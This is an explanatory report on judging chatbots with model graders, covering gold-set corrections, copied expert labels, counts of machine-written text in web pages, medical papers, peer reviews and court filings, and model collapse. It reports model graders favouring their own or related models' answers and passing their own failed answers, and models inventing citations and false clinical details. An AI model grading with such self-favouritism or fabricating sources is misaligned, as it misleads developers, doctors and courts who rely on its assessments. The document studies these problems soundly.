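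Developers can combine verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubrics for open ones. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues describe research in which the two worked better together than either did alone. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a grader to search medical knowledge bases while it looks for errors in a chain of reasoning. The training needs a human verdict on the whole chain but not on every step, which saves a lot of expert time. But a generated page that leaves out a warning would mislead the grader just as it would the pharmacist.

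### How a small gold set corrects a grader

A biased grader can still be useful for measuring a chatbot if the developer knows the size of the bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine many cheap predictions with a few trusted labels. For a test of a chatbot, the calculation is

estimate = grader's pass rate on all answers + average of (expert's mark − grader's mark) on the gold set

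with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The method makes no assumption about how the grader works, but the gold set has to be a random sample of the same kind of answers. If the developer sends experts only the difficult ones, the correction will be wrong for the rest.

Imagine a grader that marks 10,000 answers about drug interactions and passes 68% of them. Pharmacists mark another 200 from the same source, and the grader marks those too. If the 200 are perfectly typical, the results look like this:

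| | Pharmacist passes | Pharmacist fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 118 | 18 |
| Grader fails | 2 | 62 |

The pharmacists pass 120 answers (60%), and the grader passes 136 (68%). The gap is 8 points, so the corrected estimate is 60%.

The pharmacists' 200 labels would have given 60% without the grader, but with more uncertainty. Their standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 points. For the combined estimate, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula that amounts to

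√[(d − g²)/n + p(1 − p)/N]

Here *d* is the share of items on which expert and grader disagree, *g* is the gap, *n* is the size of the gold set, *p* is the grader's pass rate and *N* is the number of answers it marks alone. With d = 0.10, g = 0.08, n = 200, p = 0.68 and N = 10,000, the standard error is about 2.2 points. Without the grader, the developer would need about 490 expert labels to get the same standard error.

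The method works because the expert and the grader agree on 90% of the items. The difference between their marks is zero on those items, so it varies much less than the marks themselves. Having the grader mark a million answers would barely help, since nearly all the remaining error comes from the 200 answers the expert marked.

A poor grader can make the estimate less precise. If expert and grader disagreed on 30% of items with the same 8-point gap, the standard error would be 3.9 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the grader. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adjusting how much weight the grader's marks get, down to zero. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for calculating in advance how many gold labels a study needs. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to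 search results, where people judge single documents but the score applies to the whole list, and tests it in a live trial.

A developer can't keep using the same correction after the chatbot changes. In the example, the grader wrongly passes 18 of the 80 answers that pharmacists fail. Suppose pharmacists would pass 80% of a new version's answers. With fewer bad answers, the grader would make fewer of these mistakes, and it would pass about 83% of the new answers. Subtracting the old 8 points would give 75%, which is 5 points too low.

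Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an older formula for such cases:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The older formula uses the share of good answers that the grader passes, q₁, and the share of bad answers that it fails, q₀. In the example these are 98.3% and 77.5%, and the formula correctly returns 80% for the new chatbot. It works only if those two rates stay the same. If the new chatbot's mistakes are subtler, the grader will catch fewer of them and the developer will have to buy new labels. When nothing has shifted, the older formula is also less precise, as Chen, Lu and colleagues proved.

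### When some of the expert labels are copies

This method depends on the 200 labels being the pharmacists' own. Suppose 60 of them, or 30%, are copies of the grader's marks, perhaps because one contractor pasted the questions into the same model. The gap on those 60 items is zero, so the measured gap falls from 8 points to 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, and the estimate rises from 60% to 62.4%.

| | 200 genuine labels | 200 labels, 30% copied | 2,000 labels, 30% copied |
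|---|---|---|---|
| Measured gap | 8.0 points | 5.6 points | 5.6 points |
| Estimate | 60.0% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| Standard error | 2.2 points | 1.9 points | 0.7 points |
| 95% interval | 55.7% to 64.3% | 58.7% to 66.1% | 60.9% to 63.9% |

The copies make the result look more precise because they increase agreement. Buying ten times as many labels of the same kind narrows the interval until it excludes the true value of 60%. If every label were a copy, the gap would disappear and the developer would conclude that the grader was perfect.

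Averaging the contaminated labels without the grader would also give 62.4%, so prediction-powered inference didn't create the error. With a gold set of only 200 labels, one careless contractor can substantially distort the result. If pharmacists had marked all 10,000 answers and 60 of those marks were copies, the result would have moved by only about 0.05 points.

A developer who knew that 30% of the labels were copies could divide the measured gap by 0.7 and recover the 8 points. In practice the developer doesn't know the share, and copied labels are hard to catch. The size of the error also depends on which model the contractor used. A model unrelated to the grader might disagree with it often enough to preserve part of the gap, but models tend to make the same mistakes, so a developer shouldn't count on this.

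### Graders that favour related models

A model acting as a judge can favour models trained on its own answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained one copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers, then had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 judge the two copies against each other. On average, a judge gave the copy trained on its own answers a win rate 23.6% above the mean of the two judges' win rates for that copy.

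The effect shrank to 8.9% when the judge and the model that wrote the training data were different models from the same series, and to 2.8% with an older series from the same company. It was almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Across question types, it was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. These models date from 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

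This makes undisclosed generated text a problem for testing as well as training. If a supplier sells a developer "human" answers that GPT wrote, and the developer trains a chatbot on them and then uses GPT as the grader, the chatbot's score will probably be too high. Li and colleagues found that this bias grew with the share of generated data and that there was no threshold below which it disappeared. The graders could hardly tell which answers came from chatbots trained on their own output, so asking a grader to flag those answers won't help.

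In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each. Every model placed its own answers higher than the other seven placed them, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It appeared even though the main test hid the models' names, and revealing them reduced the average bias slightly, by 0.09 places.

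Some of this may come from shared opinions about medicine. A model whose training data favoured one drug will recommend that drug and also give high marks to answers that recommend it. The physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody knows how far each ranking is from doctors' judgments.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) had models judge answers against criteria that a program could also check, such as whether a text contains commas or code passes a test. Most models were more likely to pass a failed answer if it was their own, which differences of opinion can't explain. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to do so on the coding tests, but this ratio compares rare mistakes, since 97% of its verdicts overall were correct. On HealthBench, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points, enough to reorder leading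 models. However, Llama 4 Maverick was harder on its own answers there than on others'.

Researchers can easily mistake quality for bias when a model judges answers from its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four older families of open-weight models and found that how much a judge preferred its own family to the others mostly depended on which family wrote better answers. When it instead compared how different judges treated the same family, each family got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the rest. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, checked its graders for a similar pattern and found no strong sign of one. The bias is common, but developers have to measure it for each task.

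A gold set can correct for a grader's favouritism if it covers every model under comparison. If a grader scores its developer's chatbot 8 points too high and a competitor's 3 points too high, applying the correction for one chatbot to both will still leave the comparison 5 points off.

### Panels, hidden items and outcomes

Supporters usually answer the charge of circularity by using several graders from different companies. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote across five model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's make-up altered 18.5% of the results compared with a balanced panel. A panel is a good defence against one company's style, but leading models make many of the same mistakes, so it offers little protection against an error they all learned from the same web pages.

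Telling the grader to avoid the bias works less well than correcting its scores with human labels. Li and colleagues tested several remedies on pairs of answers that people had already judged. Prompting the grader to avoid the bias barely changed their measure of it, which was 17.8 before and 18.3 after. Adjusting the grader's scores with a separate set of human labels cut the figure to 7.3. This is encouraging for supporters of using fewer human labels, since a fairly small number produced most of the improvement, but people still had to provide them.

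Developers can also hide gold items among the answers that a grader marks and watch for a growing gap. They need to keep these items out of training and add new ones as it continues. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, a gap measured at the start would have badly understated the problem at the end. At five minutes each and the same rates as before, 200 fresh labels cost about $2,100, so a developer could afford a new set for every major version and a second opinion on each item.

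Outcome data avoid this circularity because a grader's opinion can't change what happened to a patient, but they are hard to use for training. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) scores a model's plan against the one the patient's oncologist recorded, while acknowledging that other plans may be just as defensible. As with ibuprofen and bleeding, one patient's outcome proves very little, and researchers who compare large groups must account for oncologists giving sicker patients different drugs. The recommended treatment may also have changed by the time five-year survival can be measured.

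## How much specialist writing is already machine-generated

When a developer buys 200 careful expert labels for a gold set, the labels still depend on what the experts read before they answered, and models may have written some of it. Researchers have measured generated text most thoroughly on the open web, because anyone can download samples, but they have also counted it in medical papers, peer reviews and court filings. Their percentages range from about 1% to 89%, largely because they count different things.

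### Counts of the open web

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) sampled 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web, taken between January 2021 and July 2026 and held in the public archive Common Crawl. The researchers ran every page through Open Pangram, a free detector that scores text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully generated), and flagged those that scored at least 0.2. They flagged 10% of pages in the July 2026 snapshot, and 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release.

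However, only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, and the Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random subset. If they were typical, at most about a quarter of the July 2026 pages could be newer than ChatGPT, because a larger fraction would push the machine-written share of all pages above 10%. Probably more than a quarter of the web is that new, so models have probably written a smaller share of the undated new pages than of the dated ones.

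In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled only new websites, dating each by the month in which the Internet Archive first saved it. They took the longest paragraph from each site and kept it if it was in English and had at least 100 words. By mid-2025, Pangram's commercial detector classified about 35% of the sites as generated or AI-assisted.

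*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, reports a higher figure. Graphite ran 55,400 dated English articles through three commercial detectors and averaged the results. The share of new articles written mostly by models was 36% a year after ChatGPT's release and has stayed at about 50% since early 2025. Graphite included only pages whose code labels them as articles. Publishers often add that label to help search engines, so the sample probably overrepresents companies writing to attract search traffic.

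The largest of the four counts, and the only one that corrects for the detectors' mistakes, is *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). It scored 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages and estimated that 24% contained generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

| Study | Pages counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
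| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, mostly generated | Early 2025 to early 2026 | 50% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age in all languages | August 2026 | 24% |

Estimates of the machine-generated share differ mostly because they cover pages of different ages and types. A page from 2015 that is still online lowers the share in a count of the whole web but is left out of a count of new pages. Articles are also easier and more worthwhile to generate than a clinic's list of opening hours.

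The gap between 10% and 24% is harder to explain, since both studies used Common Crawl and Open Pangram, a month apart. For pages only in English, the gap is wider, at 10% against 33%. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with little text, removed menus, used a setting that flags pages more readily, and added an estimate of what the detectors had missed. Their correction may not remove every false alarm, since it gives a 2019 share of 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on how well connected a site was, when hardly anyone was publishing generated text. The 24% may therefore be a few points too high, while Pew's 10% leaves out whatever the detector missed.

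The studies also disagree about the trend. Graphite found that the machine-generated share of new articles has been level since early 2025, whereas Visokay and colleagues found growth speeding up, from 4.6 percentage points a year before January 2025 to 8.1 afterwards. A steady share of new articles would keep raising the overall share as old pages disappear, but it wouldn't speed up the growth. The faster growth may come from site owners rewriting old pages or generating more pages that aren't articles.

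Small businesses, local groups and personal sites accounted for about four fifths of the growth. The machine-generated share was 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links to them and 11.6% on the most central ones, such as Harvard and the European Union.

### How detectors work and how often they fail

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and perplexity summarises these probabilities. If the typical word has a one in eight chance, the perplexity is 8. Generated text tends to have low perplexity because a model chose words that other models also give a high probability. Formulaic human writing, such as a standard consent form that a lawyer wrote in 1998, also tends to have low perplexity. Binoculars, a free detector, tries to allow for this by dividing the perplexity by a second number, which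 measures how unexpected one model's predictions for the same passage are according to another model. A low ratio suggests generated text.

Pangram and GPTZero instead train a neural network on labelled examples. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), Pangram's developers pair human texts with closely matching generated ones and look for difficult examples to train on. Because the paired texts share a subject, the network has to learn differences in style. Unlike a watermark detector, neither kind needs a secret key or help from the company that made the model.

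The best commercial detectors now do well on text that is entirely human or entirely generated. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Pangram 4.1 did not flag any human text as generated. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found the same for Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts, though a sample that small can't rule out a false-positive rate of 1.5%.

| Test | Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | Generated text caught |
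|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier models need only one text* | Pangram 4.1 | 0% | 96.7% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | Pangram, GPTZero | 0 of 200 | 100% |
| Graphite | Pangram, GPTZero, Copyleaks | 1.4% to 1.8% | 98% to 99.9% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pangram 4 | 2 of 20,100 | 71%, non-English |
| Visokay and colleagues | Open Pangram | 4.5%, English-only pages | 72%, English; 36%, non-English |

Pangram's false-positive rate was 1.8% in Graphite's test but 0.01% in the test by Visokay and colleagues. The two tests used different versions of Pangram and different evidence that a person wrote the text. Visokay's team used copies of pages that Common Crawl had saved before 2022. Graphite used recent copies of articles dated from 2020 to 2022, and some owners may have had a model rewrite an article without changing its date. Some of the false positives Graphite counted could therefore be correct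 detections, which is another reason to trust a saved copy over the date printed on a page.

Detectors have much more trouble with text that mixes human and AI writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labelled an essay "AI", but false positives rose sharply when "mixed" labels were counted as well. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram and GPTZero disagreed on 118 of 1,000 articles, and in 108 of those Pangram detected AI in an article that GPTZero labelled human. Much expert writing is mixed, because doctors and lawyers often draft a text themselves and have a model tidy it.

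Very short texts are also hard to classify. Dolezal and colleagues found that Binoculars wrongly flagged 35% of human texts of ten words or fewer. Formulaic writing can mislead automatic screening too. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) presents a small test that screens whole collections instead of single documents. On naturally repetitive legal and clinical text, the test raised four times as many false alarms as intended when used with a simple threshold, and it needed separate calibration for each field.

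Experts can't reliably identify generated text by reading closely. Human readers did no better than chance in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans*, and the reviewers in *Confidence without consensus?* could not reliably tell generated urology abstracts from real ones.

### When half the flags may be false

A detector's false positives matter most where generated text is rare. The Pew data show this because they include pages from before ChatGPT's release. Nearly every flagged page from 2021 and 2022 was a false positive, so those years give a rough error rate for each kind of site.

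| Type of site | Flagged in 2021–22 | Flagged in 2026 | Pages in the 2026 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 9.4% | 41,116 |
| .org | 0.8% | 4.6% | 6,363 |
| .edu | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1,571 |
| .gov | 0.3% | 0.8% | 669 |

If the error rate on .com sites stayed at 1.1%, about one in nine .com pages flagged as generated in 2026 was written by a human. On .edu sites, which mostly belong to American universities, about half the flagged pages were human-written. A collector who discarded every flagged .edu page would lose only 0.5% of the collection, but a dean who used the same flags to accuse lecturers would be wrong about half the time.

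The .edu figure is also very uncertain. One percent of 1,571 pages is about 16 pages, a count that chance could produce if the long-run average were anywhere from 9 to 26. The .gov count is five. A rise or fall in counts this small is weak evidence of a real change.

The formula that corrects a biased grader can also correct these shares. If Open Pangram wrongly flags 0.5% of .edu pages and catches 72% of generated ones, the true .edu share in 2026 was about 0.7%. Visokay and colleagues, who used a more sensitive setting and a larger sample, estimated 6.1% for .edu and 5.8% for .gov. Both sets of estimates support the view that university and government sites contain much less generated text than commercial ones, but the two .edu figures differ by a factor of nearly nine.

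### Whether generated pages contain more errors

Detectors of AI text don't measure accuracy, so Dolezal and colleagues tested it separately. They used a model to select up to five factual claims from each site in a sample, and 50 people recruited online checked them. They found no significant link between each month's share of false claims and its share of AI text (correlation −0.19, p = 0.27), and the slight tendency was toward fewer errors in months with more AI text. Most American adults in their survey expected more AI text to mean more errors.

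This study usefully tests the assumption that generated text is mostly rubbish, but it is weak evidence about expert sources. Fifty people read up to five articles each, which gives at most 250 readings, or about eight for each month of the study, so only a strong trend would show up. The checkers also had no specialist training and spent an average of 41 minutes on all five articles. They judged only the claims on the page, so a drug summary that left out the bleeding risk of taking ibuprofen with sertraline would have passed if everything it did say was true.

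### Medical papers

Biomedical papers contain far more AI writing than the web does, judging by word choice. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) tracked 379 words, such as "delves" and "potential", across 1.19 million open-access papers from 2017 to 2025. These words suddenly became more common after ChatGPT's release. Finding one of them in a single paper doesn't prove that AI helped write it, but a jump in their use across the whole field shows that AI is being used there.

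Take the word "these". On the trend from 2018 to 2022, 33% of abstracts in December 2025 should have contained it, and 50% did. If *q* is the observed share and *p* the expected one, the share of abstracts that a model helped to write is at least

(q − p) / (1 − p)

which here is 0.17/0.67, or 25%. The estimate is a minimum because it assumes that every AI-assisted abstract contains the word. Searching for any of a large set of words brings that assumption closer to the truth, and the minimum rises. The resulting estimates for December 2025 are 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers.

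An earlier count gave 13.5% of abstracts for 2024, while the new method gives 31%. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) explains that both figures are lower bounds, and that the earlier one is much looser. In simulations, the new method came within two percentage points of the right answer, but the simulations couldn't test its main assumption, that human vocabulary would have continued its earlier trend for three years. Scientists who read a lot of chatbot prose may instead have picked up its habits in their own writing.

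The 89% is the share of papers whose authors noticeably used a model anywhere in the text, not the share of text that models wrote. In passages of equal length, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections but 32% for methods sections, where scientists record what they did. In 2025, it was 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for papers from elsewhere, which suggests that many authors wanted help with their English. The estimate doesn't distinguish between papers that a model only translated and papers whose conclusions it invented.

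### Peer reviews

Peer reviews resemble paid labels more than journal articles do, because an editor asks a qualified person for their own judgment. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a detector on human reviews from 2021 and on generated imitations. For 2025, it classified 392 of 1,961 reviews (20%) for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and 50 of 406 (12%) for the journal *Nature Communications* as generated. For 2022, it flagged only two ICLR reviews and none from the journal, so false positives can't explain much of the rise. Because a single model wrote all the imitations, the detector may miss reviews generated by other models.

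Pangram ran its own detector on the reviews for ICLR 2026 and counted 15,899, or 21%, as fully generated. More than half showed some AI involvement. But the boundary between writing and polishing depends heavily on the detector. In a sample from about 600 papers at the same conference, *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared Pangram's method with one that looks at a review's content:

| | Fully generated | Human, refined by a model | Human |
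|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram's method | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Content-based method | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Both methods detect AI in more than half the reviews, but they give different estimates of how often a person did the thinking, which is what a buyer of expert judgments most needs to know. ICLR requires reviewers to disclose any use of a model and holds them responsible for its output. None of these counts shows whether the judgments in the generated reviews were worse.

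### Invented references

A reference to a paper that doesn't exist is a clear error that a computer can look for. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) gives the share of papers with a fabricated reference as one in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026.

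Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated much higher numbers. They searched databases for the titles of 111 million references and calculated how far the share without a match had risen since before ChatGPT, when missing matches reflected ordinary problems such as typing errors and obscure sources. They put the excess at about 147,000 references in 2025 across four collections of papers. For PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz's team also used, they estimated 8,140 in August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz's team found in more than three years.

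The methods explain at least part of this. Topaz's team checked only references with an identifying number. Invented papers have no genuine number, so many fakes were probably among the 28 million references the team left out. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues may wrongly count some real sources that the databases lack. Neither study proves that a model invented any particular reference, since dishonest authors can make them up too.

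People also need to review the results of automatic checks. Badalova and Mayr tested five checking tools on 104 references. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the 33 bad references but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, manual checking confirmed that 30 of the 464 suspect references were invented.

Peer review does little to stop these errors. Zhao and colleagues found that 85% of the unmatched references in a set of biology preprints remained in the journal version. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports 100 invented citations in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, another leading AI conference, even though each paper had passed three to five reviewers. The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references* reports that publishers had taken no action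 on 98.4% of the affected medical papers, and that some fake citations had already reached systematic reviews, which doctors rely on to weigh evidence.

Even so, one paper in 277 is a small share, given that a model probably helped with most of them. Many scientists who use models evidently either get no invented references or remove them. Neither count would include a model's subtler mistakes, such as citing a real study that doesn't support the claim.

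### Court filings and judgments

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. It held an estimated 712 decisions by late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that it had more than 2,000 by November 2026.

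Nearly all of these are real errors, because a court usually looked into them. Charlotin includes a few decisions where someone alleged AI use without confirmation, and leaves out fake citations that no court linked to AI. We can't calculate an error rate from the total, because nobody knows how many filings a model helped to write, and some of the growth may come from judges and opponents checking more carefully. Most of the cases also involve people representing themselves, so we can learn little from them about lawyers' work. Lawyers do use AI, though. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work in 2026.

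Errors by judges are more worrying for anyone who treats court opinions as ground truth. In 2025 a Georgia appeals court threw out a trial court's order that relied on nonexistent cases. The same year, two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew error-filled orders and later told the Senate that members of their staff had used AI to draft them. Such errors appear to be rare, but a dataset that copied the orders before the judges withdrew them would still present them as law.

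### Clinical notes

Hospitals know more than outsiders about how much of their writing is generated, because they buy the software. An ambient scribe records a patient's visit and drafts the note, which the doctor edits and signs. The Permanente Medical Group in California reported that 7,260 of its doctors had used one in more than 2.5 million visits by the end of 2024. The count comes from usage records, so it avoids the errors of style detectors, but it doesn't measure how much the doctors changed the drafts. The 31.5% that He and colleagues cite for generative AI in clinical workflows is a share of US hospitals, not of notes.

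The drafts contain errors. In an early account of the Permanente programme, a doctor mentioned scheduling a prostate examination and the software wrote that it had taken place. If the doctor misses such a mistake and signs the note, it looks like any other expert record. Hospital staff also copy old notes into new ones. Jackson Steinkamp and colleagues found in 2022 that about half the text in one large health system's notes duplicated earlier text about the same patient, so copying alone can spread an error through later notes.

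### Fewer public answers from experts

Chatbots also affect specialist writing indirectly, because people who ask a chatbot no longer ask other people in public. On Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, readers vote on the answers and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. This gave developers a large, free supply of expert answers, each with a judgment attached.

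In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. Activity on Stack Overflow fell 25% relative to the other sites within six months of ChatGPT's release. Experienced users cut back as much as beginners did, and the quality of posts, measured by votes, did not change much, so the site lost good answers as well as repetitive ones.

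Stack Overflow had been shrinking slowly before ChatGPT, and some of its users disliked its strict moderators, so AI doesn't explain the whole decline. New questions then fell from more than 100,000 a month in late 2022 to fewer than 10,000 by the end of 2025. Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen found no similar drop in programming groups on Reddit and thought the groups' stronger social ties might be the reason. When a site loses users, its old answers stay free of chatbot text, but fewer people remain to answer questions about new software.

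### The measurement that is missing

None of these studies measures the sources that experts consult most when they write labels, such as drug databases, clinical guidelines, textbooks and legal commentaries. Many of these sources are behind paywalls, so Common Crawl largely misses them. The studies also tend to measure either AI use or error. To judge the danger to expert ground truth, a developer needs to know, for the same set of entries, how many a model wrote and how much more often those are wrong.

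A study could take a random sample of entries from several reference works and have specialists check them for false statements and missing warnings, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote each one. If serious errors appeared in 2% of human entries and 4% of generated ones, the study would need about 1,140 entries of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 30 minutes per entry, $85 an hour and a supplier's share of 33%, the checking would cost about $145,000. A detector can't reliably sort short, factual entries by their style, so publishers would have to reveal which ones a model had drafted, and persuading them to do so would be harder than the checking.

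## Whether training on generated text damages expert knowledge

Developers train models on the web, where Visokay and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of pages now contain generated text. Errors on those pages could damage what a model knows about medicine or law, but a model can also lose knowledge by training on generated text that has no errors. This is because model collapse, the damage from repeated training on model output, begins with chance.

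### Two small calculations

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 notes and only one of them mentions a certain rare tumour. A developer trains a perfect model on the notes, one that reproduces every finding at exactly its original rate, and has it write 1,000 new notes. Each new note has a 999 in 1,000 chance of not mentioning the tumour, so the chance that none of them does is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

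If the next model trains only on the new notes, there is a 37% chance that none of its training notes mention the tumour. In that case, neither it nor any model trained on its output can write about the tumour. A bigger collection doesn't help if it still has only one mention. A finding in one of a million notes also has a 37% chance of being absent from a million new notes.

A finding is more likely to survive if more notes mention it. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) gives a formula for how long an item lasts. By that formula, a finding in one of the 1,000 notes has about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds, and a finding in ten of them has about an 82% chance. When a finding that began in one note survives, it has usually spread, and appears in about six notes on average. Averaged over many repetitions, the finding therefore still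 appears in one note per 1,000, which hides how often it disappears. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should judge single runs instead, since a developer can afford only one.

The second calculation concerns variety. Suppose recovery times after an operation follow a bell curve. A statistician draws 100 values from it and fits a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. She then repeats this, drawing each new sample from the latest fitted curve. Each fit makes the variance 1% too small on average, because it measures the spread around the sample's own mean, and the sample always lies closer to that than to the true mean. After 100 rounds, the average variance is 0.99^100, or about 37% of the original. In a typical run, about 13% remains, because a few runs with unusually large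 variances pull up the average.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the 1% loss, so the variance stops shrinking on average. But Suresh and colleagues proved that the variance in each run still goes to zero eventually. Larger samples greatly slow this loss. With 10,000 values per round, the original method keeps 99% of the variance after 100 rounds. Under these simple assumptions, common knowledge can therefore last a very long time, while a finding mentioned only a few times may disappear in the first round.

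### Replacing real data or adding to it

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made collapse widely known with their 2024 Nature paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model from Meta on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new version on text generated by the previous one. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When the researchers kept 10% of the original articles in every round, the model got only slightly worse.

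Nobody deletes the old web when a new model comes out, which is the main point of the reply by Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They compared replacing the data with adding to it, using linear regression, which fits a rule with *d* inputs to *T* noisy examples. The first model learns from real examples. Each model then labels *T* new examples, with random noise of variance σ² added, and the next model learns from the labels. If each new batch replaces everything before it, the test error of the *n*th model is

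σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

an earlier result by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues. If the developer keeps the real examples and adds each new batch to them, the error is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. It stays small because the *i*th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the data, so its noise is scaled by 1/*i* in the fitted rule and by 1/*i*² in the squared error.

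The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's. In the middle column, the developer throws away the real data but generates a larger set each time, so the total grows as fast as in the last column.

| Model in the chain | Each batch replaces the last | All generated, growing set | Real data kept and added to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5th | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 |
| 10th | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
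| 100th | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the bound to a wider family of statistical models. Under this bound, error can still rise to 64% above that of the first model. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that accumulating data in this way cannot improve models from one round to the next.

When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models on children's stories, error rose if they replaced the original stories with generated ones, but stayed level or fell if they added generated stories to the originals. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows little about losing human knowledge. A test on photographs of faces is more worrying, because keeping the real photographs slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it. The generated faces also lost details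 such as glasses, and rare diagnoses in medical records could be lost in the same way.

### Why one percent might matter

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, proved a result that seems to contradict the reassuring one. They also studied linear regression, but asked what happens as the dataset grows while a fixed share *p* of it stays synthetic. With *n* examples, the error is approximately

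σ²d/n + p²c²

where *c*² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic examples differs from the true one. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. If σ² and *c*² are both 1 and there are 100 inputs, a synthetic share of 1% adds an error of 0.0001. That is negligible until the dataset reaches a million examples, at which point the two terms are equal and further data soon stops helping. Because the share is squared, a synthetic share of 24% adds 576 times as much, and the two terms are already equal at about 1,700 examples.

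The two results are compatible because Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether the error grows without limit over many rounds, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether more data can remove it. The second result holds only if the synthetic examples are wrong, since *c*² is zero when they follow the true rule. "Synthetic" in the proof means any data that differ systematically from real data, so a human-written textbook with systematic errors would have the same effect.

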